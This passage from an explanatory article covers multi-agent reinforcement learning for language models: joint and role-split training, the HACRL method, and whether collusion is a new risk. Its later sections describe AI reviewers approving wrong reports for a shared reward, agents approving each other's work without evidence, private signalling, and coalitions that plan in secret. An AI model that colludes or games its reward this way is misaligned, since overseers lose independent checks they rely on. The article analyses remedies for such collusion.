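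Through paired training, however, the generator learned to finish a first attempt mainly when that attempt was likely to be right, and to complete the others on a later turn. At 1.7 billion parameters, it clearly outperformed the model trained alone when both were given the same fixed retry rule, although it used more turns.

Zeng and colleagues trained each combination only once and didn't match total tokens, parameters or computation. Their results still suggest that joint training is most likely to help when the models respond to each other over several turns. Models that answered in parallel had little to learn from each other.

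Giving each agent its own weights is another source of gains. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a searcher and a generator that shared one adapter did slightly better early in training, but a version with separate adapters overtook them. Zeng and colleagues also found that separate adapters usually reached higher scores. But when they corrected how much each role contributed to the shared update in one of their teams of agents, most of that advantage disappeared. A developer may therefore get some of the benefit without giving each role its own weights.

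### Partners that help only during training

Two models can also learn from each other without working as a team. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this approach HACRL in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*. Two models answer the same mathematics problems separately, and a fixed checker scores the answers. Each model learns from both sets of answers and works alone after training.

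Sharing answers is harder when one model is stronger. Suppose one is right 80% of the time and the other 40%. Measured against a shared average of 60%, the stronger model's ordinary answers would look good and the weaker model's would look bad. HACRL rescales the partner's scores so that each model's baseline matches its own level, 0.8 or 0.4. It then doubles the weight of the stronger model's answers when the weaker one learns from them, and halves the weight of the weaker model's answers when the stronger one learns from them. It also reduces the influence of answers the learner would have been very unlikely to write.

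These corrections were necessary. An ordinary Qwen3-4B model paired with its instruction-tuned version fell from 63.5% to 58.3% when the two shared answers without the corrections, but rose from the same starting point to 75.5% with them. Across three pairs, the six models scored an average of 3.6 points higher than models that trained alone on twice as many of their own answers. That control was not always the strongest, and the average gain is 2.7 points when each model is compared with the best of its three single-model results.

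The stronger partner improved too, perhaps because the weaker one was better at some problems. In a pair of models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller model had the higher success rate on 8.4% of the problems examined. The smaller model reached 49.3% when both models learned, 46.7% when it trained alone, and 45.2% when it trained with a frozen strong partner. This is further evidence that a partner can be more useful if it keeps learning.

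HACRL lets each model learn from the other's different attempts without making either depend on the other. Each answer gets its own score, so a model can't raise its score by covering for its partner's mistakes, and neither has to process the other's messages after training. HACRL doesn't protect against a faulty checker. If one model finds a wrong answer that the checker accepts, the other will learn from it too.

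### Whether collusion is a new risk

A sceptic can extend the one-policy view to collusion. When a writer and a reviewer share a reward for approved reports, approving a wrong report earns them both that reward. A single model that wrote and approved its own reports would have the same incentive. On this view, collusion is the familiar problem of a system exploiting its reward, and the developer should fix it by making the reward measure what the overseer wants.

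The opposing view is that some harm depends on the relationship between the models. The clearest example is a pair of sellers that keep prices high. Each earns a profit, as its owner wants, so neither owner would see a flaw in the reward. Customers lose because each seller has learned how the other will respond to a price cut. A writer and a reviewer can also develop a private signal that neither could use alone.

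The two views recommend different remedies.

| Remedy | If each model exploits a flawed reward | If the harm depends on coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward | Removes the incentive | May not help if each reward already matches its owner's wishes |
| Replace one partner | The replacement learns the same behaviour | Breaks the arrangement, at least until the new pair adapts |
| Monitor or restrict messages | Has little effect | Helps if the models coordinate through those messages |
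| Prevent repeated contact | Has little effect | Makes it harder to punish a partner that stops cooperating |

Earlier experiments provide examples for both columns. Cahyono studied two agents that approved each other's work without evidence. When one agent was replaced but the rewards stayed the same, the mutual approval usually returned. In *Colosseum*, by contrast, exposing a coalition's private planning removed most of the coalition's advantage, although the task stayed the same.

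When one developer trains two models on a shared reward, the sceptic is mostly right about the cause, so correcting the reward should come first. If approvals remain high afterwards, pairing each model with a different partner can show whether the original pair still relies on a shared convention.

It is also safer for a developer to treat the pair as one policy when counting safeguards. If the reviewer gets a higher reward whenever the writer's report passes, its approval shouldn't count as an independent check, even if it has its own weights. When the models have separate owners or rewards, correcting one model's reward may not be enough, and the developer also has to consider how the other model will respond.
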